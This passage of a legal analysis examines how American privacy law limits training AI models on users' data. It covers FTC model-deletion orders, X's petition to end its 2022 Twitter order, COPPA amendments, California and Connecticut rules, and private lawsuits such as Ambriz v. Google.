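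This result shows that a regulator should not accept a few failed attempts to extract the data as proof of deletion, because the company could make the same knowledge accessible again through a routine engineering step. It does not show that every unlearning method fails, and language models differ from face recognition models.

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, it would not satisfy the Everalbum order, which requires the company to destroy models it developed with users' data and does not offer unlearning as an alternative. A company that wanted to use unlearning instead would need the FTC to agree to different wording, and would probably have to show that the resulting model matched one retrained without the data.

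### Deterrence and proportionality

The main argument for model deletion is deterrence. The FTC has limited power to obtain money, so a company that had to delete only the data could break a promise, train a valuable model and keep both the model and the customers it attracted. Deleting the model takes away at least part of that gain.

How much a deletion order takes from a company depends on timing. The FTC began investigating OkCupid after a 2019 newspaper article and settled in 2026, almost twelve years after OkCupid transferred user data to Clarifai. By then Clarifai had probably replaced whatever it built in 2014. Everalbum may also have stopped relying on its models before its order took effect. Supporters can fairly answer that a company deciding whether to break a promise does not know how quickly the FTC will act, and may lose a model that is still making money. But the threat would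 be more credible if investigations were faster.

Critics object that the loss may be out of proportion to the violation. In the photo example, a company loses an entire model because of 1% of its data. Retraining a large general-purpose model could cost many millions of dollars, and customers who did nothing wrong could lose a service they depend on. Davis Wright Tremaine's criticism of the Kurbo order raises another concern, that the FTC can impose this loss without alleging that the model itself caused harm.

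The share of improperly obtained data is a poor measure of what a company gained from it. If 10,000 of a company's 100,000 training photos were improperly obtained, those 10,000 might be the only ones taken in poor light, and so improve the model far more than 10,000 other photos would. A minimum threshold would also be easy to evade. The company could keep all the improperly obtained photos and reduce their share from 10% to 1% by adding 900,000 public images.

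This reply is convincing when a company knew that it should not use the data, but weaker when a small amount entered the training set by mistake. In that situation, the FTC could set a deadline for retraining and let existing customers use the old model until then. The company would still have to pay for retraining, but its customers would not suddenly lose the service.

The companies in these cases did not litigate, so no court had to choose between the arguments for and against deletion. A large AI developer would have much more at stake than Everalbum did, so it would have more reason to litigate. It could argue that destroying a model punishes past conduct, while an injunction should prevent future violations. The FTC would probably answer that the company continues to benefit from the violation for as long as it uses the model.

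## How far American law limits training on private data

The FTC's warning and its deletion orders support two opposite conclusions about how far the law limits AI training. One is that the law is already strong, because a company that breaks a privacy promise to train a model commits deception and may have to delete the model. The other is that the law is weak, because it punishes companies for breaking promises, not for training, so a company can train on user data without breaking a promise if its terms allowed this before anyone signed up.

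Lawyers' advice to companies supports skepticism about how far the law limits training on private data. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* recommends avoiding "we never" and "we always" statements unless a company knows they will stay true until its next policy update. A company can follow that advice without using any less data. Companies also rely on their terms in court, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it argued that a ChatGPT user had consented to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026).

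But new terms do not cancel the promises a company made about data it already holds, so the optimist has the better argument about that data.

### The record on large AI developers

As of early December 2026, the FTC has not announced a case against any large AI developer for changing its terms to allow training on user data. No known FTC order has required a company to delete a large language model, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

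The Federal Trade Commission brought a related case in 2023, accusing Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed to delete some of the data. It did not have to destroy a model, and the case did not concern a change to its terms of service.

The FTC is also examining various AI companies' data handling, advertising and safety practices under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That section lets the agency require companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing.

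The FTC's current leadership takes a narrower view of Section 5 than its predecessors did. In December 2025, the agency set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It concluded that the facts in its own complaint did not show a violation. The law firm Proskauer infers that the FTC is now reluctant to bring cases about speculative harm. That reluctance would affect unfairness cases about training more than deception cases.

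The lack of cases is weak evidence that the FTC approves of training on old data. Its investigations are normally private, and a company that heeded the 2024 warning would give it no grounds for a case. But the FTC has not yet made a large developer delete a language model, so the threat of deletion is less credible than the Everalbum order alone would suggest.

### X and the 2022 Twitter order

The social network X, formerly Twitter, wants the FTC to release it from a privacy order, partly to build AI faster. Twitter first came under an FTC order in 2011, after hackers got into its internal systems. From 2013 to 2019, it targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security. The government charged that this was deceptive and violated the 2011 order. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a new order, which runs until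 2042, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). Elon Musk bought the company that October.

Twitter used the contact details internally and did not give them to advertisers, so the case is closer to AI training than Gateway or 1Health. It shows that the FTC can treat purely internal reuse as deception.

The 2022 order also adds duties that Section 5 does not impose. Suppose X decided to train a model on users' direct messages:

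| | Section 5 alone | With the 2022 order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No duty to document the decision | A risk assessment, and a written privacy review if the risk is material |
| Outside checks | None | An assessor approved by the FTC reviews X's privacy program every two years |
| FTC requests for information | A formal demand, which the company can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel | Sworn answers within 14 days |
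| Misleading users about the training | Normally no penalty for a first violation | Up to $53,088 per violation |

In the privacy review, X would have to describe the notice and consent it planned, explain why it considered them sufficient, and identify any limits arising from the context in which it collected the messages. The FTC would ask about the same things in a case over changed terms, but in the review X must address them before it starts training.

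The FTC's Twitter privacy order does not ban AI training, and it excludes information that users intend to make public. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X by default lets xAI, another Musk company, train its Grok chatbot on American users' public posts and their conversations with Grok. The order's review duties probably cover private conversations with Grok but not public posts.

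On May 15, 2026, X Corp. asked the FTC to set the order aside or end it by December 31. Its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) argued that compliance takes engineers away from building AI. It cited the Rytr decision and President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which tells the FTC to seek changes to orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". X also said that new management had replaced everyone responsible for the violations, that other privacy laws already protected its users, and that FTC staff had used the order to ask about the company's dealings with journalists.

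X put the cost of compliance at nearly $17 million since 2022. The advertising watchdog Check My Ads (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and other groups replied in a joint comment that about $15.6 million went to lawyers and auditors and about $1 million to staff time. By those figures, staff time was only about 6% of the cost, which makes the claim about lost engineering work hard to accept. Privacy reviews could delay products in ways these costs don't reflect, but X named no delayed product in its argument about AI.

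The Rytr comparison is also weak. The FTC's order barred Rytr from offering a particular AI service, whereas X can train models and offer any AI product. The FTC also dropped the order because it no longer believed Rytr had broken the law.

X makes a similar claim about its own case, relying on a private lawsuit over the same advertising. In January 2026, a California appeals court held in *Yeh v. Twitter* that Twitter had clearly told users in its privacy policy that it used their contact details for both security and marketing. The groups answered that a Section 5 case depends instead on whether Twitter misled a reasonable person when it asked for the phone number. If general wording in a policy is enough to disclose an unexpected use, many other companies could train on old data under the policies they already had.

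The groups' most practical objection was that, without the order, the FTC would have to build any new case from scratch. They also cited the FTC's 2024 account to Congress that Musk had directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order, and that security staff had intervened. If that account is right, the order affected conduct inside the company.

Other opponents focused on X's identity and motives. Budington (2026) wrote in *EFF and Allies* that X should not escape its duties by changing its name. Three Democratic senators argued in a letter that a company seeking weaker oversight to speed up AI work deserves more scrutiny (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like a political favor.

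Twelve states led by Iowa supported X (MediaPost, *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*, 2026). The law firm Kelley Drye questioned the FTC's habit of imposing 20-year orders (Villafranco, *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, 2026). That criticism is reasonable in general, but the FTC imposed this order after finding reason to believe that Twitter had violated an earlier one.

Public comments closed on July 2, and the commissioners were then due to vote, but they do not appear to have published a decision by early December. In 2023, X asked a federal court to end the order, but the judge essentially said he lacked the authority, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*. The order's survival therefore depends largely on the commissioners.

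A court order is harder to remove. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026) reported that TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $300 million to settle a children's privacy case, plus another $100 million if the court lifted an earlier consent decree against its predecessor. A month later, a judge refused to approve the settlement, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The extra $100 million suggests how much a large company may value release from an old order.

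### Stricter rules for children's data

Under the FTC's COPPA rule, an operator must get new parental consent for any material change in how it uses a child's data. The FTC does not need to show that the operator broke a promise or injured anyone.

The FTC published amendments to the rule on April 22, 2025, and gave companies a year to comply with most of them. Two changes bear directly on AI training:

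- **Separate consent.** Operators must let parents agree to the collection and use of a child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary on the rule, the FTC said that disclosing data to train or develop AI is not integral. A homework app would therefore need separate consent before giving children's essays to an AI company.
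- **Limited retention.** Operators may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which they collected it, and never indefinitely. They cannot keep old recordings merely because the recordings might one day be useful for training.

COPPA does not protect teenagers, and the separate consent requirement applies only to disclosure. A company that trains its own model can therefore ask for permission in its general request to parents, provided it tells them about the training. The statement about AI is in the FTC's commentary, not in the text of the rule, so a company has some room to contest it.

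### State limits on new uses

The California Consumer Privacy Act goes further than Section 5 because it restricts new uses of data even when a company has broken no promise. A covered business may use personal data only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to its original purpose, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context in which it collected the data. State regulations base this test largely on what consumers would reasonably expect. If a new use fails the test, the business needs consent.

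The regulations give an example close to the Everalbum case. People who use a cloud storage service would not expect the company to use their data to develop an unrelated face recognition service, so that use is probably incompatible. A broad privacy policy would not automatically make it compatible, but clear disclosure counts in the company's favor. The act also excludes much publicly available information.

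On January 13, 2025, California's attorney general issued an advisory on how existing state laws apply to AI. In it, he urges developers to be open about whether they train on consumers' information. The advisory creates no new duties, but it shows companies how the state's chief law enforcer interprets the law.

Connecticut's legislature passed SB 1295 in 2025. Since July 1, 2026, the act has required covered companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. A company that makes a material retroactive change must also notify affected consumers and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it already holds.

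Connecticut requires a company to disclose whether it uses personal data to train language models, so the company can no longer rely on a phrase like "improve our services." If it falsely says no, the FTC can bring a case under Section 5 over that specific statement. The disclosure duty does not stop a company from training on the data, and it does not cover image generators or face recognition.

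State attorneys general can also enforce their states' bans on unfair and deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. They accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The suits show that states will sue a large developer without waiting for the FTC, though the core allegation is not about training data.

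### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could override these state rules but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output.

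Neither an executive order nor an FTC policy statement can repeal a state statute. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) urged the agency to withdraw it. The proposal concerns what AI systems produce, so it poses little obvious threat to California's limits on data use. Connecticut's disclosure duty may be more vulnerable, because the executive order also targets state laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A federal privacy statute could override both states' rules.

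### What private lawsuits can add

Users cannot sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. They have to rely on contracts, state consumer law or laws against intercepting communications. These suits can lead to payments to users and, unlike most FTC cases, to rulings from judges.

In February 2025, a federal judge in California let *Ambriz v. Google* proceed. The plaintiffs had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu. They alleged that Google's customer service software listened to their calls without their consent, which would violate California's wiretapping law. Google argued that it was only a tool of those companies, much like a tape recorder.

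The judge disagreed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. At that stage, they did not have to show that Google had trained on the calls. To win, they would still have to prove that Google intercepted the contents of their calls without consent. The law allows $5,000 per violation, so a large class could seek far more than most FTC settlements have cost.

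This theory works best against an outside company that listens to someone else's conversation. It fits poorly when people send material directly to the company that trains on it, as chatbot users do. Those users may also face the argument that succeeded in *Yeh*, that they agreed to the use by accepting a privacy policy. The California Supreme Court is reviewing *Yeh*, but only to decide who has standing to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

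Children may be better able than adults to contest consent, because a company would find it harder to rely on a privacy policy that a child accepted. A proposed class action filed in October 2026 accuses OpenAI of training its models on sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. COPPA does not let parents sue, but a federal appeals court held in *Jones v. Google* in 2022 that the statute does not block state-law claims over the same conduct.
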